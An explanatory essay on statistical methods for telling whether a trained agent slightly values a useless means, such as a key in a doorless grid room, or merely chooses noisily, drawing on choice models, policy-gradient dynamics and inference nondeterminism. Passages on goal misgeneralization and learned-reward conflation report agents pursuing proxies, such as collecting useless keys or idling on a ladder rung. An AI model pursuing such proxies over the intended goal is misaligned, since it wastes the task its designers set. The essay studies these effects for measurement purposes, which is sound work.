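# Telling a small intrinsic valuation from choice noise in trained agents

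## What does it mean for an agent to pay for a useless means?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. After training, it may pursue not only the outcomes that were rewarded but also things that merely helped it reach them. This is hard to establish when the pursuit is weak, because trained agents' choices are partly random. If an agent occasionally puts effort into getting a useless object, it may value the object to some degree, or it may have made a random error.

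Suppose an agent has learned to reach a green square behind a locked door. In training it had to fetch a key every time, because nothing else opened the door. A tester then puts the agent in a room that has the key and the green square but no door. The agent usually takes the shortest path, straight to the square, but sometimes makes a detour for the key first. The training setup is a standard exercise, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a small grid world for reinforcement learning. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model both kinds of room, and it picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs.

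### Means, ends and the price of a detour

A policy is the rule, learned in training, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Where the routes to the square and the key diverge, the agent's policy assigns most of the probability to the route to the square and a little to the route to the key. Reward is the number that the environment returns. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines Richard Sutton's hypothesis that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of rewards. The example with the key assumes only that the task's designer specified a reward for reaching the square.

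An end produces reward directly, and a means helps bring about an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and this single choice is consistent with both. Her choice at a meal where vegetables did nothing for her health would be more informative. The room without a door tests the agent in the same way. The key in it is a useless means, which is an object or state that helped the agent reach its goal in other settings but cannot help in the setting under test. Whether the key is useful depends on the room, regardless of what the agent knows about it.

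In Door Key, the detour reduces the agent's reward, which is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for reaching the square and nothing for failing to. If the limit is 100 steps, each extra step lowers the reward by 0.009, and a detour of eight steps lowers it by 0.072. Other tasks give a flat reward and discount it for delay. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, arriving at step 20 is worth 0.818 and arriving at step 28 is worth 0.755, so the same detour lowers the reward by 0.063. The two schemes differ near the time limit, where one more step in Door Key can lose the agent the whole reward. For a language model that never trained on either reward and has only a prompt to go by, the natural measure is the number of steps, and converting it into reward is the tester's convention.

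Intrinsic valuation, written v, is the value an agent's choices place on a thing beyond what it contributes to the task, measured in task reward. Willingness to pay is the most task reward the agent gives up to obtain the thing. If the agent's choices involve no randomness, the two are equal, and the agent makes the eight-step detour for the key if v is above 0.072 and otherwise leaves it alone. An agent that chooses partly at random will occasionally give up far more than v by mistake, so the most it ever gives up for the key is a poor guide to v.

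Here, "worth" and "values" describe a stable pattern in choices and imply nothing about experience, so even a very small network can value a key. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, likewise use "preference" for a disposition to choose one thing over another, and leave aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, are interested in welfare, but they also treat behaviour as a measure of a system's preferences rather than of its conscious experience. They concede that on more demanding conceptions of preference, their results are not strong evidence that the models have preferences.

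### Two hypotheses about the same detours

The agent loses some value c by taking the detour, so fetching the key has a net value of v − c, compared with zero for walking straight to the square.

Under the noise hypothesis, v is exactly zero. Every detour is a loss of c, and the agent takes it only because its choices are partly random.

Under the valuation hypothesis, v is positive but small. Without randomness, the agent would fetch the key whenever c was below v and leave it whenever c was above v. Randomness only blurs this threshold, so the agent skips some keys when c is below v and fetches some when c is above v.

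Both hypotheses include randomness, so showing that an agent's choices are noisy is not evidence against the valuation hypothesis. That hypothesis also doesn't imply that the agent will collect keys however long the detour. If v is 0.03, taking the eight-step detour, which gives up 0.072, is a mistake under either hypothesis, and the two differ only on shorter detours.

### How training could give a key a worth of its own

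In training, the agent always needed the key. A policy that fetches keys for their own sake would therefore behave almost the same as one that fetches them to open doors, and would earn nearly the same reward. This makes a positive v possible, but not necessarily likely.

Marklund and colleagues describe one mechanism that would. It concerns reward functions that developers learn from human choices instead of writing by hand, and it turns on the difference between the reward of a state and its value. The reward is what the agent collects in that state. The value is, roughly, what it can expect to collect from there on. In a room with a locked door, having the key in hand brings no reward but has a high value. A learned reward function r̂ conflates the two when, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

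r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V\*,

where r is the true reward, V\* is the value under the best policy, and β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation.

Reward learning can make a means, such as capturing a queen or holding a key, look rewarding in itself, because people judge behaviour partly by what they expect it to lead to. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model a person who compares two short stretches of behaviour by adding the reward collected so far to the reward she expects after each stretch ends. A chess player who cares only about winning will often favour the stretch in which her side captures the queen, because she expects it to lead to a win. The usual method of reward learning assumes that she compares only the reward already collected. If both stretches are single steps from the same state, the reward of that state cancels,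 and her choice depends on the difference in value between the two states where the steps end. The method treats this as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data of this kind, provided the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer stretches, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

In some environments, a slight degree of this conflation does great damage. The paper's example has three states. In the common state the agent receives no reward, and each attempt to leave for the instrumental state succeeds only with a small probability ε. The instrumental state gives a reward of −1 per step, and from there the agent can move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The best policy always moves on. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, it averages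 about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental state 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying there forever yields 5 per step, while always moving on averages about 1.03. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst result the environment allows. By the general theorem, the same thing happens for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, once M is large enough and ε small enough. Something similar happened in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

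The theorem covers only the three-state world, as Marklund and colleagues point out, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real learned rewards. Carrying the argument over to the key takes some further care. The damage in their example comes from the agent's being able to sit in the instrumental state for ever, whereas a room with one key offers one pickup. A small error in the reward stays a small v there, and costs at most a short detour. (This is also a reason to look for small valuations: the same v attached to a state that the agent can revisit at will might not stay harmless.)

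In a room without a door, the key has no value under the value function, because it brings the agent no closer to the square. A learned reward that copied value perfectly in every room would therefore never lead an agent to pursue a useless key. A positive v requires the assumption that the learned reward came to favour holding the key in rooms with doors and that this generalised to rooms without them. That seems plausible if every human comparison came from rooms with doors, but the theorems don't establish it.

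This mechanism cannot operate where the reward is hand-written and correct, as in Door Key, but another can. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn a proxy for the rewarded goal when the two occurred together in training and the proxy is easier to learn, for instance because it occurs more often. Their own agents went out of their way to collect surplus keys that opened nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) writes such a proxy as an explicit reward function that rewards collecting keys as well as opening chests with them. The reward per key is a positive v by construction, and the larger it is, the longer the detours worth making.

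### What a pickup rate leaves open

Suppose the agent makes the eight-step detour in 20% of trials. Under the logit rule, the log-odds of a choice equal the value difference divided by the noise scale. A v of zero with a noise scale of 0.052 and a v of 0.05 with a noise scale of 0.016 fit that rate equally well, so the tester can't determine v from the rate alone.

More observations do not solve the problem unless the tester also assumes something about the agent. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits any behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions, well or badly. It shows that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A key-fetching policy therefore fits an agent for which nothing has any reward and whose planner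 produces these actions regardless. It also fits an agent that greedily maximises a reward for exactly these actions, and one for which the actions are bad and whose planner always picks the worst option. Preferring the simplest account does not help, because these degenerate accounts are among the simplest. The paper's formal setting has deterministic policies, though it notes that the setting can also emulate pseudo-random ones.

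Their solution is to add assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation alone cannot supply. In the key test, the natural assumptions are about the noise. For example, we might assume that the agent makes a mistake less often when the mistake would lose it more reward, and that it is no more likely to move towards a key by mistake than towards any other object that looks similar and would lose it as much reward. Any conclusion about v is only as reliable as these assumptions. Even if we accept them, "does the agent value the key?" combines three questions that need separate answers.

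The tester first has to check whether the pickup rate exceeds what noise would produce. Some pickups happen only because the object lies on the agent's route. In a test with a coin, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often their agent would have run into the coin if it had been invisible. A similar base rate applies to the language model that Arghal and colleagues studied, because it collected the key automatically when it stepped on the key's cell.

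A tester can also check whether the excess shrinks as the agent loses more task reward by going for the keys. An agent might head for keys at the same rate whether the detour takes two steps or twenty. Such a habit is systematic, so it is more than noise, but v has no definite size because the tester finds no amount of lost reward at which the agent starts to give up the keys. Tagliabue and Dung reason similarly about language models. They count it as evidence of stable preferences if a model trades its apparent preferences off against costs and rewards as a coherent ordering would predict.

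Even a price-sensitive excess can have a source other than intrinsic valuation. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a person guiding a robot to a treasure on a grid. She wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so she prefers the robot to exit on the left. An observer who assumes that her beliefs are correct will conclude that she likes the left edge for its own sake. A tester can misread a key-fetching agent in the same way. Door Key gives the agent a view of only seven by seven cells, so in a larger room a policy may fetch the key early in case there is a door out of view. For that agent the key is still a means, and v is zero. Arghal and colleagues gave their model the whole grid as text, so no door could be out of view. They conjecture instead that the model had absorbed an association between keys and progress in games. If such an association moves choices up to some price and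 no further, it meets the definition of a positive v, even if training never rewarded getting a key.

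## How does a choice model turn a value into a probability?

Both hypotheses about the key leave some of the agent's behaviour to chance, so telling them apart requires a model of how chance affects choices. The usual one is the random-utility model, in which the agent assigns a value to each option, a random shock raises or lowers each value, and the agent chooses the option with the highest total. The shocks can lead the agent to choose a lower-valued option, but this happens less often as the gap in value grows.

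The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this in 1927 to explain why people comparing two similar stimuli do not always give the same answer. People answer correctly more often when the stimuli differ more, which *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) counts among the most robust facts in psychology. Thurstone gave the shocks a normal distribution, and statisticians now call the resulting model probit. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived a similar model from the assumption that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. It follows that each option has a fixed weight, and that the agent chooses it with probability proportional to that weight.

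The economist Daniel McFadden turned these ideas into a practical statistical method, beginning with *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972). In a later survey, *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976), he traces his approach partly to Luce's work and partly to Phoebe Cottingham's problem about how highway routes are selected. An agent deciding whether to detour for a key faces a similar problem on a smaller scale.

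### The logit rule

Let d be the value of going for the key minus the value of walking straight to the square. The agent goes for the key if d + ε₁ > ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the shocks to the two options. How often that happens depends on the distribution of the shocks. The logit model assumes the shocks are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that such a shock falls below x is exp(−exp(−x/τ)), where τ, the noise scale, sets how widely the shocks spread.

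Suppose first that ε₁ equals some number x. The key then wins if ε₂ is below x + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−(x + d)/τ)). To get the overall probability, we average this over all values of x, weighting each by the Gumbel density (1/τ) · exp(−x/τ) · exp(−exp(−x/τ)). Substituting z = exp(−x/τ) makes the integral easy:

P(key) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−z) · exp(−z · exp(−d/τ)) dz = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/τ)).

The odds of choosing the key are therefore exp(d/τ), and the log-odds are d/τ, which is the logit rule. If the options are equally good, the agent chooses the key half the time. If the key is worse by one noise scale, the agent chooses it 27% of the time, and if it is worse by three, 5% of the time.

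With more than two options, the probability of each is exp(value/τ) divided by the sum of that expression over all options. Machine-learning researchers call this formula softmax, and a language model's sampling temperature affects its output probabilities in the same way as τ. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the formula for agents that make a series of decisions. There, the value of an action includes everything the agent expects to collect afterwards, so the value of a first step towards the key covers the whole route.

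Their derivation also doesn't require the agent itself to be random. The shocks can be considerations that the agent observes and the tester does not. Such an agent always picks the option it ranks highest, and seems random only to the tester. If a grid-world policy reacts to the colour of a wall that the tester never recorded, τ includes those reactions along with every other source of apparent randomness.

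### The choice curve for a key

A real policy may also have a bias, b, towards the key's label or position. It might drift to the right in most rooms, for example, and the key might be on the right. Adding b to the net value of the detour, v − c, gives the choice curve:

log-odds of taking the key = (v + b − c)/τ.

Arghal and colleagues' language model picked up the key 17% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.59. If the agent had to give up the same amount, c, for the key in every run, then v + b = c − 1.59τ. Both v and b could be zero, with c = 1.59τ, but many other pairs of values also fit. Their sum could even be negative. For the eight-step detour, c is 0.072, so a noise scale τ of 0.077 would put v + b at −0.05, which would mean that the agent is averse to the key and very noisy. The rate does give an upper limit on v + b, since under the logit rule an agent that takes the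 key less than half the time must have a v + b below c.

Testing an agent at several prices, rather than one, lets us estimate both τ and v + b. Suppose the agent takes the key in 65% of trials when the detour is two steps (a price of 0.018) and in 11% when it is eight (a price of 0.072). The log-odds fall from 0.62 to −2.09, a drop of 2.71 over a price difference of 0.054. Dividing the price difference by the drop gives a τ of about 0.020. The log-odds reach zero at the indifference price, which equals v + b. Here it is about 0.030, or a little over three steps.

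This calculation gives τ in units of reward only because it assumes that the agent counts a unit of task reward as exactly one unit of value. In ordinary logit models, as Bierlaire points out in *Derivation of the logit model*, the data determine only the products of the scale parameter and the coefficients, so researchers usually set the scale to 1. The same problem arises with a language model that never trained on the reward and gives each lost unit some unknown weight w. Its log-odds are (v + b − wc)/τ, so the slope gives only w/τ. The indifference price, (v + b)/w, is still the amount of task reward that the agent treats as equal to the key. A tester who is unsure how much an agent cares about the task should therefore trust the indifference price more than τ.

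Testing more prices cannot separate v from b, because the two enter the equation only as a sum. An agent that values the key at 0.03 and has no bias produces exactly the same curve as one that values it at zero and has a bias of 0.03. Separating them requires the sham object, a second object that has the same bias but was never useful.

### Three accounts of an error

The logit rule is one version of what economists call a Fechner model, in which the agent has a fixed value for each option, noise disturbs that value, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. In another model, the agent usually picks the better option but occasionally ignores the values. With a constant lapse rate, it makes a twenty-step mistake as often as a two-step one. Alternatively, the preference itself may vary. The key may be worth 0.1 to the agent in one trial and nothing in the next, and the agent may choose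 correctly given what the key is worth to it at the time.

Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, consider all three for people choosing between gambles. Based on earlier experiments, they regard a constant error rate as inadequate in most circumstances. That judgement may not apply to a trained agent, because a developer can give it a constant lapse rate by making it act at random in a fixed share of steps.

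Varying preferences are much harder to tell from Fechner noise. If v changes from trial to trial, the agent picks up a key that requires giving up c only on trials in which v exceeds c. When v follows a logistic distribution around its mean, the share of such trials falls along exactly the logit curve as c rises, so the two accounts predict the same pickup rates for a single key. Their predictions differ if the room contains two identical keys, one nearer than the other. Whatever v is on a given trial, the nearer key is better, so an agent whose preferences vary never goes for the far one, while an agent with independent noise on each option sometimes does. In people, according to Butler and colleagues, the basic Fechner model predicts many more choices of plainly worse gambles than experimenters usually observe.

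Their own experiment tested whether an option has the same noise whatever it is compared with. They had 138 students choose repeatedly between bets. A safe bet gave a 90% (or, for some students, 65%) chance of £10, and a risky bet gave a 25% chance of £40. Each was offered against sure sums of £4 to £10, and also against small chances of £60. The choices implied more noise in the risky bet when the alternative was a sure sum, but more in the safe bet when it was a small chance of £60. The basic Fechner model cannot account for both results, because it gives each bet a noise that does not depend on the alternative. For the key, this means a τ estimated from one kind of comparison may be wrong for another. A longer detour might well be noisier than a short one, because it contains more steps at which the agent can go wrong.

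In practice, an agent may have Fechner noise and lapses at once. Let λ be the lapse rate and g the probability that a lapse ends with the key. Then

P(key) = λg + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−(v + b − c)/τ)).

The pickup rate no longer falls below λg, however high the price. Leaving lapses out of the model can distort the estimates badly. Suppose an agent has a true v + b of 0.03, a τ of 0.02 and a lapse rate of 10%, and half of its lapses end in a pickup. It takes the key in 63% of trials at two steps and in 5% at twenty. Almost all the pickups at twenty steps are lapses. A tester who fits the plain logit rule to these two rates gets a τ of 0.047, more than twice the true one, and an indifference price of 0.043 instead of 0.030. Estimating v + b, τ, λ and g together takes at least four prices, including some so high or so low that only a lapse could produce the unexpected choice.

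### What choices reveal without assumptions about noise

The Gumbel distribution is used for convenience, and McFadden's survey lists several alternatives for two-option choices, including the normal distribution and the much heavier-tailed Cauchy distribution. These distributions can give similar pickup rates for moderate detours but very different rates for long ones. Suppose that, under each of them, the agent takes a worthless key 25% of the time at some detour length. At five times that length, the pickup rate is 0.04% with normal noise, 0.4% with logit noise and 6% with Cauchy noise. A few pickups at very long detours could therefore be strong evidence against the noise hypothesis or no evidence at all, depending on which distribution the tester chose, possibly for ease of calculation.

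Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that a tester who assumes only that the noise averages zero cannot infer a preference between any two options from choice probabilities. A choice rate shows how often the value difference plus noise is above zero. The tester wants the average of that sum, which can be positive even if the sum is usually negative.

In their example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Her attitude to risk varies, and she takes the sure payment 60% of the time. Averaged over her attitudes, however, the gamble is better by about 0.05 units of utility. Her preference for the sure payment is at most 0.83 units, while her preference for the gamble can reach 2.31. Anyone who assumes symmetric noise will wrongly conclude from her choices that she prefers the sure payment.

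Something similar could be true of the key. If the net value of fetching it is around −0.01 in 83% of trials and around 0.10 in the other 17%, the agent fetches it only 17% of the time, even though the average net value is slightly positive. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners, but here uncertainty about the shape of the noise is enough to make the agent's values ambiguous, even if it is perfectly rational given its momentary values.

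Testing at many prices helps if the noise has the same distribution at all of them. The pickup rate at price c is then the share of trials in which v + b plus noise exceeds c, so the choice curve traces out the whole distribution of v + b plus noise. The tester can calculate the average from the curve without assuming the noise is symmetric. This requires prices across the full range, including negative ones, where the agent gives up more by leaving the key than by taking it. (The key could lie on the shortest path, so that the agent has to walk around it to avoid it.) But the assumption that noise does not change with the comparison failed in Butler and colleagues' experiment.

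Alós-Ferrer and colleagues offer another solution for human choices, using response times. People decide faster when one option is clearly better. If decisions always get faster as the momentary value difference grows, then fast choices of an option indicate large differences in its favour. In the problem case of the key, the agent would leave the key slowly, because the value difference was close to zero, and take it quickly, because the difference at that moment strongly favoured taking it.

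Their theorem makes this exact. Suppose someone chooses x with probability p and y with probability 1 − p, and let F(x)(t) be the share of the x choices made by time t. Then x is at least as good as y on average if

F(y)(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] · F(x)(t) for every t.

In other words, at any time, the choices of y so far must not outnumber the choices of x. If x is leaving the key, chosen 83% of the time, the factor is 83/17, or about 4.9. When a tenth of the decisions to leave it have finished within a second, no more than 49% of the decisions to take it may have finished by then. The condition doesn't depend on the shape of the noise or on exactly how speed relates to value. If the noise is symmetric, as logit assumes, the condition always identifies the preferred option correctly, so a tester who believes in logit loses nothing by using it.

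It is hard to see how to apply this to most trained agents. A small policy network does the same amount of computation for every action, so it has no response times in the relevant sense. A language model that reasons before it acts takes longer over some decisions than others, so the length of its reasoning could substitute for response time. But the theorem would apply only if the reasoning got shorter as the value difference grew, and the tester would first have to show this on choices where the values are already known.

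### Duplicate options

Luce's assumption about ratios is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the logit rule satisfies it. The odds of choosing the key over the direct route depend only on the values of those two options, whatever else the room contains. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, call this property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".

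The assumption that each option gets an independent shock fails most clearly when two options are nearly the same. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus half the time, and the bus company adds a red bus that is identical except for its color. We would expect her to drive as often as before and divide her bus trips between the two. But if the model keeps the car and the blue bus equally likely, and the red bus is as good as the blue one, each option gets a probability of one third. The model gets this wrong because it gives each bus an independent shock, when whatever makes her want to take a bus on a particular morning, such as snow, applies to both.

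Bierlaire's *Nested logit* describes a fix that groups the buses together. The value of the group is the value of one bus plus τ_bus · ln 2, where τ_bus is the scale of the noise that distinguishes the buses from each other. The extra term is there because the better of two random draws is, on average, better than a single draw. The probability of choosing the car becomes 1/(1 + 2^(τ_bus/τ)), which is a third if the two noise scales are equal and approaches a half as τ_bus approaches zero. Wise and Hausman solved the problem with a probit model in which the shocks to different options can be correlated.

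Duplicate options matter for the key because a grid offers many routes. Suppose an agent with a τ of 0.02 and no interest in the key is in a room with one direct route to the square. If there is also one eight-step detour through the key, the logit rule predicts a pickup rate of 2.7%. If there are six such detours of equal length, and each counts as a separate option with its own shock, the predicted rate is 14%. A tester who treated the six as one option would conclude that the agent values the key at τ · ln 6, or 0.036, which is worth a four-step detour. The six routes probably share much of their noise because they share many of their steps, so the true pickup rate would lie between 2.7% and 14%. Even so, the layout of the room can produce an apparent v when the agent places no value on the key.

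### Randomising on purpose

All of this assumes that an inconsistent chooser has a best option and sometimes misses it. Some economists have argued instead that people vary their choices because they like to randomise. In 2017 Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva had 80 people choose repeatedly between the same lotteries and offered to let a coin flip decide for a small fee, which some people paid. Agranov and Ortoleva also argued that differences in expected utility did little to explain how inconsistent people were.

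Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, dispute the second claim. The original lottery pairs were either very close in value or very far apart, and the analysis had separate terms for "hard" and "easy" pairs. Those terms absorbed nearly all the effect of value. In a new experiment with many intermediate pairs, people were more inconsistent the closer they were to indifference, as the Fechner model predicts. The same participants also stated how they would like to randomise, and the proportions they stated did not match those in their repeated choices. In a further experiment, participants chose a costly coin flip only 4.5% of the time it was available, and 165 out of 221 never did. So a taste for randomising exists, but it seems a poor explanation of people's ordinary inconsistency.

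For trained agents, the softmax formula has two possible explanations. Rawat and Rust show that it follows if random Gumbel shocks are added to the options' values and the agent always picks the highest total. It also follows if there are no shocks and the agent's reward includes a bonus for spreading out its choices. In a given environment, the first agent chooses each action with the same probability as the second.

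## Where does the randomness in a trained agent's choices come from?

The noise scale τ covers everything that makes an agent choose inconsistently between options whose values stay the same. In a trained agent, this includes randomness developers add on purpose, rounding errors in the hardware, and mistakes training has not removed. A tester can switch some of these off, but others are part of the agent.

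### Exploration and sampled actions

During training, an agent has to try actions that currently look inferior, or it would never discover that some of them are better. In epsilon-greedy exploration, a common method, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The developer therefore knows the agent's lapse rate exactly, and a tester can remove these lapses by setting ε to zero.

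If the tester leaves ε-greedy exploration on, it randomizes single steps, not whole detours. With ε at 0.1 and four directions to move in, the agent has a 2.5% chance of moving in any given wrong direction at each step. It can easily reach a key one cell off its route by chance. But after each random step it heads for the square again, so reaching a key four cells off the route by chance would take four such steps in a row, which has a probability of less than one in a million. This kind of noise therefore can't explain frequent long detours.

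Policy-gradient methods train the action probabilities directly. The agent has a score for each action in each situation, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. The randomness is therefore part of the policy. A tester can make the agent take the highest-scoring action every time, but that is a different policy from the one used to collect reward in training.

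### Mistakes that training has not removed

Softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so an agent that samples its actions always has some chance of making a detour. How much chance depends on the training. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) covers the simplest case, a tabular policy, which stores a separate score for every action in every state. Training changes a score in proportion to

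(how often the agent visits the state) × (probability of the action) × (advantage of the action).

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the advantage of an action in a given state as the value of taking that action minus the value of following the policy from that state.

Suppose the agent chooses once between the direct route and an eight-step detour for a worthless key, and taking the detour reduces its return by 0.072. The strength of the training correction depends on the detour's probability times its advantage. When the agent takes the detour half the time, the advantage is −0.036 and the product is −0.018. When it takes the detour only 1% of the time, the product is about −0.0007, so the correction is 25 times weaker even though each detour still reduces the return by the same amount.

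The last mistakes therefore take the longest to remove. If training follows the exact gradient in small steps, reducing the probability of the eight-step detour from 10% to 1% takes about seven times as long as reducing it from 50% to 10%. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% takes almost ten times as long as reducing it from 10% to 1%. Mistakes that lose less reward also last longer. When the probability of the eight-step detour has fallen to 1%, that of a two-step detour that also started at 50% is still about 4.5%.

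The logit rule also predicts more cheap mistakes than expensive ones, but the shape is different. Under the logit rule, the odds of a detour fall exponentially with its price. In this example, once detours are rare, their probability is roughly inversely proportional to the price multiplied by the length of training. A tester who fits the logit rule to such an agent would get a τ that depends partly on when the developer stopped training. (A bonus for randomness in training changes this, because it gives the probabilities a level to settle at.)

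In theory, more training is unlikely to remove such mistakes completely. In the tabular case, the policy's shortfall in value shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of training steps. For problems with a single repeated choice, *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that the probability of the best action approaches one in the limit, which no real training run reaches. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a problem that softmax policy gradient can be extremely slow to solve, even though the best policy is to take the same action in every state where the agent has a choice.

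But these results concern mistakes that the agent could make in training. If every training room had a locked door, the agent never visited a room without one. The first factor in the formula is then zero for such a room, and a tabular policy would still have its initial scores there. A neural network has sensible scores there only because it generalises from other rooms, and no training step penalised the useless detour to the key. So we can't argue that an agent that didn't value keys would have lost the habit with enough training, unless the key was useless in some of the training rooms.

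### What greedy selection reveals and hides

Making the agent always take its top-scoring action removes both exploration and leftover detours, as long as the better action already has the higher score. An agent with accurate values then fetches the key whenever the detour reduces its return by less than v, and skips it when the reduction is larger. If it takes a two-step detour (a loss of 0.018) and refuses a four-step one (0.036), v lies between those two numbers. At least for an ideal agent, the tester can conclude this without a model of the noise.

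Real agents have approximation errors. Suppose v is zero, but the network overestimates the value of the two-step detour by 0.02. Under greedy selection, the agent will then fetch the key in that room every time, as if it had a small, stable valuation. Repeating the trial won't distinguish the two, because nothing changes between repetitions. Varying the room can help, because an error unrelated to keys should favour the key in some layouts and the direct route in others. Greedy selection also hides how close a choice was, since an agent whose policy gives the key a 49% probability takes the direct route just as consistently as one whose policy gives it 0.1%.

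Near-ties of this kind seem to be common. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measured how often the greedy action changes during training in deep Q-networks, which learn to estimate the value of each action. In a typical run on Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of all states. The paper describes most of this change as possibly unnecessary, and finds that it contributes significantly to exploration. An agent saved one update later might therefore have acted differently in about a tenth of states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn as the unexpected change in outputs for states that were not in the batch used for the update. A room without a door would never have been in a batch, so the agent's greedy action there could keep drifting throughout training. A tester with access to several late checkpoints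 can check whether the preference for the key persists across them.

### Differences between training runs

Two training runs of the same code can produce different agents, because they may start from different random weights and see different experiences. Fixing the random seed doesn't always make the runs identical. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reviews several earlier studies that found that nondeterminism in the software and hardware causes about as much variation as changing the seed. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) warns that reinforcement learning is sensitive to initialisation and can settle on a suboptimal policy without any diagnostic sign.

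Variation between training runs isn't noise when the tester is measuring one particular agent. If one run produces an agent with a v of 0.03 and another produces an agent with a v of zero, both results can be correct. The variation becomes noise when the tester wants to know whether a training method produces agents that value keys, which requires several separate runs. Fully controlling the seed and the arithmetic would reproduce the first agent exactly, but wouldn't show whether it was typical.

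### Sampling temperature and rounding errors

A language model writes text in small units called tokens. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides the logits by the sampling temperature, applies softmax, and draws a token. At a temperature of zero, it takes the token with the highest logit. Suppose a model chose the key with a single token and did so 17% of the time at a temperature of 0.7. The same logits would give 25% at a temperature of 1 and 4% at 0.35. A pickup rate for a language model is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports the temperature.

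Setting the temperature to zero often fails to make a model's output repeatable. Computers round the intermediate results of long sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In a 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributed the variation mainly to batching, rather than to the order in which parallel calculations on a graphics processor happen to finish. A server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size varies with the load. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be fully repeatable for a given batch and still give a request slightly different results in a different batch.

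This usually doesn't change the text. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, however, it can reverse their order, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that everything the model writes afterwards can then diverge. An agent at temperature zero might therefore fetch the key in one run and not in the next because of other people's requests to the same server.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on token probabilities. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor, repeating each test 50 times alongside different requests. For about 90% of the candidate tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01%, and for about 1% the variation reached 5%. Nearly all the large variations were in tokens with probabilities from about 0.2 to 0.8, although the logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities. This is because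 of softmax, where raising the log-odds by 0.1 moves a 50% choice to 52.5% but a 2% choice only to 2.2%.

So rounding errors hardly matter when the model strongly favours the direct route, and matter most when it is close to indifferent. They can also change which token is most probable, which a change of temperature cannot do. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together but keeps their order. Fu and colleagues tested only one number format on single processors, and expect that spreading a model over several processors could add further variation.

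A tester who controls the server can switch this off too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software with a mode whose results do not depend on the batch. The mode is about 34% slower on average, compared with the 61.5% slowdown Thinking Machines Lab reported for its own version. It also lets the user fix each request's random seed, so the same request gives the same text every time, even at a positive temperature. The choice is no less random, because a different seed can still produce a different choice.

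### Reading the probabilities directly

If the tester can inspect the network, she may not have to sample, because a single pass gives the probability of every action. She can read off a probability of 0.3% that would take thousands of trials to estimate by counting choices. For a detour of several steps, she can multiply the probabilities along each route and add the results for the routes that include the key.

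This removes sampling error, but it doesn't explain why the probability is 0.3% rather than zero. The agent might value the key slightly, have a bias towards that side of the room, or retain a habit that training never corrected. Softmax gives every action with a finite score some probability, so a positive probability alone isn't evidence for any of these explanations.

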